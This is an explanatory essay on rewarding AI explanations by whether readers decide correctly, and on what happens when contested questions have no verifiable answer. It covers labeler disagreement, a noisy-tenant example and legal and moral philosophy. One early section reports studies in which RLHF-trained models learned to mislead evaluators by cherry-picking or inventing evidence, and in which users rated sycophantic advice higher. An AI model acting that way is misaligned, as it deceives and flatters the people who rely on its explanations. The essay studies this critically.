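# Rewarding AI explanations on contested questions that have no settled answer

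## Paying for good decisions, and questions with no result to check

People increasingly make decisions after reading explanations from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers can train a model to explain better through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An outcome-grounded explanation reward bases this score on whether people who read the explanation then decide correctly.

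The basic arrangement has four steps.

1. Someone poses a question about some material, such as a post, a scan or a case file. The trainer holds a recorded answer, which the model does not see.
2. The model reads the material and writes an explanation.
3. A recipient, meaning a person who reads the explanation and then makes a decision, chooses an answer.
4. The explanation earns a reward if the decision matches the recorded answer.

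*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied this scheme to short Reddit posts. The recipient had to decide whether a person or an AI system had written the post, and answered "human" or "AI". The explanation listed features to look for without giving a verdict. During training, a statistical model of human readers took the place of the recipients.

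The scheme draws on decision theory. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines a decision task by the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, the prior probability of each state, and a utility function that scores every pairing of action and state. An explanation's practical value, which can be negative, is people's average score when they see it minus their average score with the same material and no explanation.

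They also prove that a perfect reasoner who already had the material and the model's prediction would gain nothing from an explanation computed from those two things, because it could contain no further information about the world. Explanations are useful only because real readers miss things. Whether a given explanation helps them catch what they missed has to be tested, and the results so far are discouraging. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, roughly half of which supplied explanations, and it found that the explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

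### Why not reward the explanations people like

The obvious alternative is to ask people which explanation they prefer and reward that one. Much of the industry trains models in roughly this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that score well with the second. The advantage of this method is that it works on any question, because people can prefer one explanation without knowing the answer.

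People may prefer explanations that help them less. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI, which was wrong a quarter of the time, gave a recommendation and explained it with either four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized. Participants trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they were better at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw the similar plates.

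That experiment involved no training. Training a model to win approval can widen the gap. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, then trained it on a reward learned from ordinary user preferences. After the training, evaluators with three minutes per question approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after, the share of evaluators who accepted the wrong answer rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned, among other things, to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. The models in the study had 7 billion parameters and were well behind current ones, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being weak.

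People's approval of a reply depends partly on whether it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic advice, which sides with the user, 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic advice, and rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different standing instructions. When told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the model still answered 81.9% of factual questions correctly after a user had repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. It answered 59.6% correctly with no such instruction, and 8.7% when told to agree and validate. But people who talked with the accuracy-first version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the uninstructed version.

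This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the accuracy figures come from factual questions, whereas the ratings come from conversations about content moderation, a four-day workweek and single-use plastics. No participant chose a wrong answer over a right one, and the instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as how readily it disagreed.

People do sometimes prefer the explanations that help them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants who read a language model's explanations answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the model's prediction and 60% for the model alone. They also rated those explanations most favorably. Without the LSAT's answer key, the researchers could not have known that the explanations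 participants preferred also improved their accuracy.

### Known, delayed and absent answers

An outcome-grounded reward needs a resolution, which is an event or proof, independent of anyone's opinion, that shows which decision was correct. An answer key is one form of resolution. Some questions already have a resolution, some will get one later, and some never will.

The correct answers for the Reddit posts were known from the start, because Shu and colleagues took the human-written posts from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and generated the AI versions themselves. A known answer can depend on human judgment without being a matter of opinion. In the reading test that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people with no time limit had decided the correct choices, but anyone who doubts a choice can check it against the passage.

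Some questions have an answer only after the decision is made. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes one such task, predicting whether a person will be re-arrested, and another whose answer already exists when the decision is made, telling deceptive reviews from genuine ones. When the answer is delayed, a trainer can wait for it or use old cases whose outcomes are known.

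A sound decision can turn out badly, which complicates rewards that wait for the outcome. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, consider a traveler deciding whether to book a flight that may be late. Their payoffs are 0.5 for booking a punctual flight, −1 for booking a delayed one, −0.5 for passing up a punctual flight and 0.8 for passing up a delayed one. If the probability of delay is *p*, booking is worth 0.5 − 1.5*p* on average and not booking is worth −0.5 + 1.3*p*, so booking is better whenever *p* is below about 36%. Someone who books at 20% and is then delayed chose well and had bad luck. A reward based on that single flight would score the explanation wrongly, but over thousands of flights the luck averages out and better explanations should still earn more.

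Sometimes the decision determines whether anyone learns the answer. Guo and colleagues give the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. She learns whether the disease is present only if she orders it, and they assign a fixed payoff to not ordering it. Even then, the question has a definite answer that a biopsy would show.

"A four-day workweek should become the standard" is a different sort of claim. Trials can measure output, sick leave and wages, and the results may change people's minds, but they don't settle how much free time is worth relative to lost production, or who should bear the cost. A contested question is one on which informed people persistently disagree and that has no available resolution. It may have a correct answer that nobody can verify, or no correct answer at all, and in both cases the trainer has nothing to check a decision against.

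In their theory, Guo and colleagues count any use of an explanation as a decision task if the true state of the world can be defined and the person deciding is uncertain about it. Contested questions meet only the second condition. Hullman and colleagues found the same limit when they reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Seven fell outside their framework because they dealt with perceptions, such as perceived fairness, or with subjective appraisals of things like music and films.

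The notation allows a trainer to add a "correct answer" column to a table of contested questions, but someone still has to supply the answers.

### The noisy tenant

In an invented case, a tenant plays music on most weeknights until about half past eleven. The neighbor downstairs, who gets up at five for work, has kept a diary of the noise and complained to the landlord. The lease forbids "unreasonable" noise but sets no cutoff time or decibel limit. The tenant replies that the floors are thin and that the volume went down after the landlord's first letter. A housing officer has to decide whether the tenant's conduct was unreasonable.

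Some questions in this file could be settled. A sound recording could show whether music was playing at 11:20 on a particular Tuesday, and how loudly, but no recording could show whether playing it was unreasonable.

A trainer might look to an official decision instead. Suppose the landlord takes the tenant to a tribunal, which finds the conduct unreasonable. The ruling ends the dispute because the tribunal has the authority to decide, but that authority doesn't prove the decision correct. A higher court might reverse the ruling, but the reversal would also rest on authority. Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote of his own court in *Brown v. Allen* (1953) that the justices were "infallible only because we are final".

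Even that finality can be temporary. The Supreme Court accepted racially segregated railway carriages in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896, but held segregation in public schools unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. If a dataset had treated the prevailing ruling as the correct answer, the rewarded view of segregated schooling would have reversed between 1953 and 1955.

A ruling resolves the question of how the tribunal would rule. That is useful to a lawyer advising the landlord whether to sue, and a trainer could reasonably reward explanations that help lawyers forecast rulings. The housing officer, however, was asking about the tenant's conduct. A ruling from a tribunal that hears both sides and gives reasons may well be better evidence of that than a quick poll, but it is still somebody's judgment.

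Most files never reach a tribunal, so the trainer asks ten labelers whether the conduct in the tenant's file was "unreasonable". Labelers (also called "annotators") are people whose judgments become training data, and the group that supplies the labels is the labeler pool. Six of the ten say the conduct was unreasonable and four do not.

The trainer can record their answers in two ways. A hard label keeps a single answer, usually the majority's, which here is "unreasonable". A soft label keeps the share of labelers who gave each answer, here 60% "unreasonable" and 40% "not unreasonable". Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of how language researchers handle disagreement among labelers, note that annotation often relies on majority voting. They say this practice assumes a "single ground truth", and warn that true experts can be outnumbered in a vote. The hard label also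 discards the size of the majority, so this file would get the same label if all ten labelers had answered "unreasonable".

The label also depends on who is in the pool. Suppose exactly 60% of a large population would call this conduct unreasonable, and we draw ten people from it at random. The chance of a majority for "unreasonable" is about 63%, and the chance of a tie is about 20%. In the remaining 17% of draws, the majority goes the other way and reverses the hard label, even though the file and the population are the same.

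The file can go through the four steps with the hard label as the recorded answer and the housing officer as the recipient. She reads the model's explanation and makes her decision. If she answers "unreasonable", the explanation is rewarded. If she answers "not unreasonable", as four of the ten labelers would have, it gets no reward, even if it set out the lease, the diary and the tenant's reply fairly and she weighed them carefully.

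For the Reddit posts, the recorded answer was who actually wrote the post, so an explanation that moved a reader to that answer also moved them to the truth. For the tenant's file, the recorded answer is the opinion of six people, with four disagreeing, so an explanation that moves a reader to it may not move them to the truth. When the label is a vote on a contested question, does the reward still measure how well an explanation helps readers decide, or only how well it moves them toward the views of the people who supplied the labels?

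## Why labelers disagree: mistakes, unclear questions and conflicting values

The 6–4 vote on the tenant's file doesn't show why the ten labelers disagreed. They may have different convictions about how much quiet neighbors owe each other. But of the four who sided with the tenant, one may have skimmed the diary, another may have taken "unreasonable" to mean "in breach of the lease", and a third may have thought both answers defensible and picked one because the form required a choice.

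Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the item, the task and the labeler. An item can lack context or use ambiguous language. The tenant's file, for example, doesn't record how loud the music was after the landlord's first letter. The task includes the instructions, the answer options and even the order of the questions, and fine-grained rating scales produce more variation than two-way choices. Labelers bring moral values, political attitudes and personal habits, and some rush or choose whatever answers maximize their pay. These sources interact. How clear the tenant's file is depends on the question, since it shows whether the neighbor complained but not whether the conduct was unreasonable.

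Some of the disagreement seems to come from the items being labeled. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models classify political texts from 14 published studies. The texts that divided the students also tended to divide the crowd workers and the models. Carelessness alone can't explain this pattern, because slips of attention would fall on texts more or less at random. The pattern could come from badly worded texts or from questions on which people's values conflict.

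Xu and Jurgens also distinguish random from systematic variation. Random variation would come out differently if the same people did the work again. Systematic variation follows a pattern, as when labelers who care most about sleep vote against noisy tenants in file after file. A trainer can reduce random variation by asking more people, because slips in opposite directions partly cancel out. Asking more people does not remove systematic variation; it only gives a more precise measure of how the population divides.

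A confusing instruction can mislead most labelers in the same direction, and someone torn between two values may answer differently on different days, so mistakes aren't always random and values don't always produce consistent answers.

Some researchers avoid the word "disagreement" because it implies that the conflicting answers can't all be right. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, including cases where several options are correct. Real datasets also contain plain errors. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four labelers judged how the sentences in each of 500 pairs relate logically and wrote 1,933 explanations of their labels. They then reviewed the labels and explanations, including their own, and found that errors were often mixed in with legitimate differences. A trainer therefore can't assume that every minority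 label records a considered view.

### How often labelers contradict themselves

Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that labelers give inconsistent answers around 25% of the time. It comes from *Consistency is Key* (2023), in which Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues asked American crowd workers to label the same short texts twice, two weeks apart. The study had four tasks with 50 texts each: spotting offensive language, classifying sentiment, judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and judging whether a phrase refers to something (anaphora). Sixteen people finished both rounds.

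| Task | Two labelers agree | Same labeler agrees after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The survey reports the figure correctly. Labelers disagreed with each other about 33% of the time, and with their own answers from two weeks earlier about 26% of the time. A few careless people didn't cause this, since even the most consistent labeler repeated only 81.5% of their answers, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%.

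The researchers deliberately picked texts that had divided earlier labelers, so the 25% is not a general error rate. People are presumably more consistent on easy texts. The sample was also small. Still, contested questions resemble the difficult texts more than the easy ones, and the researchers note that labelers in an earlier study of hate speech agreed with themselves at almost the same rate, 74.5%.

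Inconsistency on this scale is unlikely to explain the tenant's 6–4 vote by itself. If every change of answer was a slip on a yes-or-no question, a slip rate of 15% per answer would produce this much inconsistency. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 26% of the time. If all ten labelers thought the conduct unreasonable and each slipped at that rate, exactly four would dissent in about 4% of such files. A dataset with thousands of files would still contain some 6–4 votes caused by slips alone.

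### Disagreement that the form creates

Most labeling forms use forced choice, meaning that the labeler must pick one option. The alternative is to let labelers select every answer they consider reasonable, which researchers call a response set. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in a study of language models that rate other models' outputs. Developers usually check such ratings against a single human label per item.

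Suppose that six labelers consider only "unreasonable" an acceptable answer to the tenant's question, and four consider only "not unreasonable" acceptable. Forced choice gives a 6–4 split. Now suppose that all ten consider both answers acceptable, but six pick "unreasonable" when they have to choose. Forced choice gives the same split. With response sets, where labelers mark every answer they consider acceptable, the two answers would get six and four endorsements in the first case, and ten each in the second. Nobody in the second case thinks anyone else is wrong, so the apparent disagreement comes entirely from making labelers choose one answer.

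Guerdan and colleagues model forced choices as *O* = *F*(*E*θ\*), where θ\* is the share of people who would hold each response set after careful reading, *E* describes the errors they make, *F* describes how they choose one answer from their set, and *O* is the resulting distribution of answers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if nobody makes errors, θ\* can be worked out from *O* only when the form has an option for every response set. A yes-or-no question has three response sets (yes, no, or both) but only two options. Adding a "both are reasonable" option, with an instruction to use it whenever it applies, would be enough for the tenant's file.

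The extra option can also save money. In the simulations, one rating per item with the option was as useful for choosing a model to act as judge as three ratings per item without it.

They then tested five commercial language models on a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The usual way of choosing a model to act as judge selected one that performed up to 34% worse than the model chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the work to 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a maximum shortfall of 31%.

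The toxicity test can't measure how often labelers see two reasonable answers, because the people who rated the comments had to choose a single answer. The researchers had to assume what share of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They tried values from 0 to 40%, and which judge was chosen as best depended on the value.

### Judges, public comments and moral anecdotes

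Judges sometimes disagree even when they have read the file carefully and know the rules. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Shanshan Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) collects judges' votes from about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights. An applicant there claims that a state violated one or more articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the judges vote on each article separately. Only about 7% of the 17,604 votes were split. In the seven-judge chambers, only one judge dissented in roughly 60% of the split votes.

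The researchers looked for features of a case that were associated with closer votes. Judges split slightly more evenly when the accused state scored high on an index of democracy. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a vote splits, averaged 0.51 in these cases, compared with 0.48. Judges also split more evenly when the court regarded the applicant as vulnerable. The researchers report a p-value of 0.006 for this second difference, but their test statistic of −1.89 would normally give a p-value of about 0.06.

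Xu and colleagues used the court's own list of "key cases" to measure legal uncertainty. They expected more disagreement in these cases but found slightly less. They conclude that social and political context matters more than unclear law. However, they acknowledge that the court may add cases to the list after the judges have already agreed, so the list is a poor measure of unclear law.

They also trained LegalBERT, a small language model specialized in legal text, to predict from the facts of a case which articles the court would find violated. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms, was 69.3 out of 100 on unanimous votes and 53.7 on split ones. Split cases were therefore harder for the model, as they presumably were for the judges. Among the split cases, however, the model's difficulty had almost no correlation with how evenly the judges had divided (−0.068).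 On average, the probability the model gave an outcome differed from the share of judges who voted for it by about 41 percentage points.

LegalBERT is far less capable than current models, and the test contained only 112 split votes, so these results are weak evidence of what a stronger system could do. The votes themselves are more informative, because carelessness probably doesn't explain most of them. But the counts don't show whether a dissenting judge read the law differently or gave more weight to a different value.

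In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied 1,260 public comments on a proposed US Department of Agriculture rule about what shops must stock to accept SNAP, the federal food benefit. Four language models classified each comment as supporting or opposing the rule and named its main argument. The models' average accuracy on support or opposition ranged from 92.7% to 95.6%, measured against the researchers' labels for 150 comments.

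The models agreed much less about the arguments. One model sorted the comments into an average of 137 themes and another into 237. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between different models' lists of themes averaged 0.03, compared with 0.13 for the same model given differently worded prompts. Some of that gap comes from vocabulary, because the measure treats "cost" and "expense" as different themes. When the researchers instead supplied 17 expert-written categories, there were no more deep disagreements, in which the four models chose three or four different themes. Najera and colleagues argue that the categories suppressed the disagreement without resolving it, since a comment that makes several arguments still has to go in one category.

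The study used four models and one human reader rather than a pool of labelers, and they were asked what each comment argued, not whether the rule was a good one. But it shows how the same comments can look uncontroversial or divisive depending on the question labelers are given.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collects 32,000 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. It includes about 625,000 ethical judgments from readers, roughly 20 per anecdote, and readers disagree about many of the anecdotes. They can blame the author, the other party, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. That last option makes the vote counts more informative than a forced yes or no, because readers who need another fact to decide can say so instead of guessing. However, the readers are self-selected users of one forum who have heard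 only one side of the story, and the counts don't show what values they hold or whether they would vote the same way again.

### Tests that separate the causes

One round of voting cannot distinguish the causes of disagreement, even when the form is good and the labelers are careful. If 60% of a large population firmly believe that the tenant was unreasonable and 40% firmly believe the opposite, ten people drawn at random have about a 25% chance of casting exactly six votes for "unreasonable". The chance is the same if everyone in the population is undecided and answers "unreasonable" with a probability of 60% on any given day. Every other vote count also has the same probability in both cases, so we could not tell from one round of voting, however large, which population we had sampled.

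Asking the same ten labelers again would show whether they have firm views or are undecided. If they have firm views, all ten should repeat their answers. If each is undecided and has a 60% chance of choosing the majority answer each time, the probability of repeating an answer is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, so about five will. The second vote might be 6–4 in either case, so the trainer has to record who gave which answer. The trainer also has to wait long enough for people to forget their answers, which is why Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks.

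Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to classify disagreements by asking labelers the same question more than once. They reasoned that if labelers differ from each other but each repeats their own answer, the item is probably subjective. If labelers also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labeling is poor. To test this, two researchers independently marked items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two often disagreed, and their final classifications had no significant relationship with the labelers' consistency. Repeating a question can therefore measure how stable a labeler's answer is, but it doesn't reliably explain why labelers disagree.

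A labeler can also be consistently mistaken. Someone who wrongly believes the lease bans music after eleven will give the same answer every time. Asking labelers for their reasons, as *VariErr NLI* did, would expose that error.

How to fix an unclear question depends on what is missing. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous when it lacks necessary context and vague when it relies on a poorly defined concept. The tenant's file has both problems, since it omits the volume of the music and never defines "unreasonable". More facts can help with the first problem and better wording with the second.

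Clearer wording can greatly increase agreement between labelers. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, about references to an adversary's domestic politics, and had the same three coders label the texts again. Agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The coders were the three authors, who had written the new instructions and seen the texts before, so practice may account for part of the gain.

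In the tenant example, a trainer could specify that the question is about fair treatment of a neighbor, not breach of the lease. If most of the four dissenters then changed their answers, they had probably been answering a different question from the other six. The trainer could also get unanimity by defining any music after eleven as unreasonable, but that would decide the dispute for the labelers instead of clarifying what they are judging. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

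The trainer could also add facts, such as sound recordings from the neighbor's bedroom and an inspector's report on the floors. If the vote moved to 9–1, the labelers had mostly been guessing differently about the missing facts. If it stayed at 6–4 and both sides accepted the recordings, missing facts would be a less likely explanation. The new facts might also increase disagreement by giving the labelers more to weigh.

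Both tests need a comparison group that answers the original question a second time. At the rate Abercrombie and colleagues found, two or three of the ten labelers would change their answers even if the trainer had changed nothing.

If labelers are still split after all of this, the trainer can check whether their votes follow their values, using a questionnaire that doesn't mention the case. For example, the trainer might ask how they weigh freedom at home against a neighbor's rest. If the labelers who put rest first consistently vote against noisy tenants, conflicting values explain at least part of the disagreement, though one side could still be right. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more strongly than geographic or cultural background did. They also cite studies linking political and racial attitudes to judgments of toxicity.

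These links vary by task. Demographic traits don't consistently explain labels in less socially charged work, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. A group's average label also doesn't reliably predict how any one member will label. Ten people voting on one file are far too few for this test. A trainer who compared their votes with 20 unrelated traits would expect about one to look statistically significant by chance. The test needs many labelers and many noise disputes, with the values measured before anyone votes.

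If a study of that size confirms the link, recruiting more people who prioritize freedom at home could reverse the tenant's hard label, even if every labeler reads the same file carefully and answers the same question.

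## Whether contested legal and moral questions have correct answers

Even if a change in the labeler pool can reverse the tenant's label, one of the two labels may still be correct, or neither may be. Philosophers of law and morality disagree about whether hard questions have correct answers, and the six votes for "unreasonable" mean quite different things depending on which view one takes.

### Right answers in hard legal cases

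In *No Right Answer?*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1978) argues that even when a statute is unclear and good lawyers disagree, the law almost always has an answer, and the judge doesn't simply have to choose. He imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Few of the legislators thought about the question when they voted, and they are now evenly split.

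Dworkin begins with legal terms such as "valid", "liable" and "guilty". If a contract is valid, the judge has a duty to enforce it, and if it is not valid, the judge has a duty to refuse. A legal system could have a middle category, such as Dworkin's invented "inchoate" contract, signed by someone between 16 and 20, which a judge has discretion to enforce or not. But lawyers don't talk as if their own law had such a category, because they treat "not valid" as the opposite of "valid".

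It is still possible that neither description is true of Tom's contract. Dworkin's answer depends on his account of legal truth, in which a claim is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it more strongly than it supports the opposite claim. A justification is better if it fits more of the settled law, and when two fit equally well, the better one comes closer to capturing the rights people really have. In a developed legal system, with many statutes and precedents, two justifications that require different verdicts are unlikely to fit equally well, and even less likely to also be equally good morally. Dworkin therefore expects ties to be so rare as to be "exotic".

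Dworkin argues that a contested legal question can have a correct answer even if nobody can prove it. Critics object that lawyers can know every fact about a case and still disagree, with neither side able to prove the other wrong, so it is unclear what could make an answer true. Dworkin replies with a game in which scholars discuss David Copperfield as though he were a real person. They accept a claim about him if it explains what Dickens wrote better than its denial does. They might argue about whether David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth, which Dickens neither says nor rules out. Nobody could prove the answer, but the players can tell good arguments from bad ones. A skeptic who insisted that no answer was better than any other would probably start taking sides once he joined the game.

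The reply shows that people can have reasons for a claim they can't prove, but not that those reasons always favor one side. Dworkin thinks ties are rare because the law is so dense, but he acknowledges that he hasn't ruled out a philosophical argument to the contrary.

If he is right, and the labelers are interpreting the lease, the 6–4 vote records ten attempts to find a hidden right answer. Its value as evidence of that answer depends on how well the ten labelers know housing law and reason about rights. Crowd workers who have never read a tenancy case would be poor judges of what fits the settled law.

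### Gaps in the law

H. L. A. Hart, Dworkin's predecessor in the chair of jurisprudence at Oxford, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal terms have an "open texture". They have a core of clear cases surrounded by uncertain ones. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart thought this uncertainty arises because lawmakers can't foresee every case, so they haven't decided what they want in the ones they missed. Lawmakers who banned vehicles to keep the park peaceful, for example, never weighed that peace against children's enjoyment of toy cars.

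Hart says that whoever decides such a case has discretion in weighing the competing interests. In a passage that Oxford Law Blogs quotes, he denies that these cases have one uniquely correct answer and describes the decision as "a reasonable compromise between many conflicting interests". The tenant's lease is a good example. Its ban on "unreasonable" noise covers drumming at three in the morning but not boiling a kettle. Music until half past eleven is somewhere in between, and the landlord may never have thought about it.

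Dworkin objects that a vague word in a statute doesn't make the law vague, because lawyers also have principles for interpreting vague words. For example, a court could apply such words only to clear cases. Tom's contract would then be valid because it isn't clearly "sacrilegious", and the tenant's music would be allowed because it isn't clearly "unreasonable".

Hart had already pointed out that principles of interpretation are themselves written in general terms, so they reduce the uncertainty without removing it. Lawyers can disagree about what counts as a clear case, or about which principle to use. Dworkin thinks these disputes also have right answers, whereas Hart thinks existing law doesn't settle all of them. The vagueness of legal language isn't enough to show which of them is right.

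The way judges vote also doesn't settle whether contested legal questions have correct answers. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, collected 489 US Supreme Court cases in which one majority opinion and one dissent answered the same question in opposite ways. For 110 of these cases, they asked ten language models to predict how a particular justice had answered. Without information about the justice, the models' accuracy was 50% by design. When the models received an anonymous profile of the justice's legal philosophy, based on earlier opinions, their average accuracy rose to about 62%.

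The justices' philosophies therefore seem to help predict their answers. We would expect this if they were using discretion, but also if they were disagreeing about which justification of the law is best. Dworkin considers a more extreme case, in which a machine predicts each David Copperfield scholar's opinions from blood chemistry. He argues that even then the scholars would have reasons for thinking one reading better than another.

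If Hart is right, a 6–4 split among careful people who know the rules is evidence of a gap in the law. If the case were in the clear core of "unreasonable", we would expect something closer to 10–0. The split doesn't show how a judge should fill the gap, and the labelers, unlike a judge, have no authority to fill it.

### Rival readings of one concept

W. B. Gallie (1956) offers a third possibility in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. He imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no scores or referees, where the champions are the team that plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for height, swerve or spin, and each team's supporters call it "the champions". At any moment one team has the largest and loudest crowd, and everybody may agree that it is the effective champion. The other teams' supporters still maintain that their own team plays best, and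 they try to win people over, but not from "any vulgar wish to be the majority party".

Gallie thinks that art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life work roughly like this. He gives seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can rank the importance of those parts differently without absurdity.
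4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All sides accept the authority of an original example.
7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to preserve or develop what was good in that example.

Social justice, for instance, has two main interpretations. One is that people should get what they have earned, and the other is that everyone who cooperates should have the means for a worthwhile life. Two people who interpret it differently could agree on every measurement from a trial of the four-day workweek and still disagree about whether its results were just.

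Gallie added the sixth and seventh conditions to answer a possible objection, that these people are merely confused because they use one word for two ideas, and that the dispute would end if each idea had its own name. Likewise, the fast bowlers and the straight bowlers might simply be playing different games. Under Gallie's conditions, the teams are playing the same game if they all model their play on the same earlier team, whose bowling was both fast and straight, and differ only about which quality mattered more. He accepts that real examples are less tidy. The original example of democracy, he says, is a long and vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality.

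When applied to a neighbor, "reasonable" meets the first five conditions fairly well. It is a term of approval, and whether it applies depends on the hour, how loud the noise was, how thin the floors are and how the tenant responded to complaints. It is harder to find an original example that everyone accepts. The charge of confusion is therefore more serious for "reasonable" than for "democracy", and some of the ten labelers may have been answering different questions.

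If all ten people were using the same concept, the vote shows that the concept has rival readings and how many people in this pool favor each. The six may have given most weight to the neighbor's lost sleep, and the four to the fact that the tenant turned the music down. The six correspond to the larger crowd in Gallie's skittles example. Gallie says no general principle could decide which use of such a concept is best, but he thinks a good argument can still justify a wavering person in changing sides, and that committed opponents can recognize its force without being persuaded.

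### Disagreement without a mistake

Each of Gallie's groups thinks the others are wrong. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, asks whether a disagreement can be faultless, meaning that A believes some claim *p*, B believes not-*p*, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes that he isn't. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully.

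A short proof seems to rule out disagreements in which neither side is mistaken. Suppose A believes *p* and B believes not-*p*. If *p* is true, B believes something untrue, and if *p* is false, A does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken.

Kölbel rejects the proposal that Olivia and Felicity are only reporting their preferences and so don't contradict each other. Suppose that on Monday someone believes both that Matisse is better and that she prefers Matisse. She then studies more paintings, and by Wednesday she thinks Matisse isn't better. She now regards Monday's first belief as false, but the second is still true, because on Monday she did prefer him. The two beliefs must therefore be different.

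Kölbel instead changes the last step of the proof. He makes truth relative to a perspective, which assigns a truth value to every claim, and defines a mistake as believing something untrue from one's own perspective. "Sardines are tasty" can then be true from Olivia's perspective and false from Felicity's. Some disagreements still involve a mistake. If one person correctly believes that a room contains 25 chairs, nobody else can correctly deny it.

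*Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* raises a problem for this view. People who discover that others disagree with them sometimes ought to reconsider, but if a disagreement is faultless, the disagreement itself never requires either side to change its mind. Kölbel's view can accommodate this result for disagreements about the taste of sardines, and it also allows for ordinary errors about taste. In one of his examples, Bob may think Grace Kelly prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, and a disagreement could lead him to check.

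This works well for food, and Kölbel takes most of his examples from matters of taste, although he also lists moral value as a candidate. It works less well for the tenant's case. A housing officer who learned that four sensible colleagues disagreed with her would probably recheck her reasoning as well as the facts. She would be treating "unreasonable" as a judgment she could get wrong, and not only by her own standards.

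If Kölbel's view applies to the tenant's question, the vote is evidence only of the voters' standards. The conduct was unreasonable by the standards of six voters but not by those of the other four. If they all read the file properly, all ten answers may be correct, each from the perspective of the person who gave it.

### Moral facts

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In one essay, Dworkin gives the example that slavery might be unjust "just because slavery is unjust", not because people believe it is or have a convention against it. He doesn't argue there that moral facts exist. But Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, says Dworkin's theory of law depends on there being right answers to most evaluative questions, and that the logic of moral talk already treats moral views as fallible. People who come to oppose a practice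 they once defended usually say they were wrong, not just that their standards have changed. A society that unanimously approved of slavery would still have been wrong, which is hard to explain if its approval set the standard.

Kölbel asks realists to explain disagreements in which neither side seems to have made a mistake. If two people have all the relevant evidence and reason flawlessly, realists must explain how one of them can still end up with a false belief. Either something is wrong with the method that led her to it, or she should have suspended judgment.

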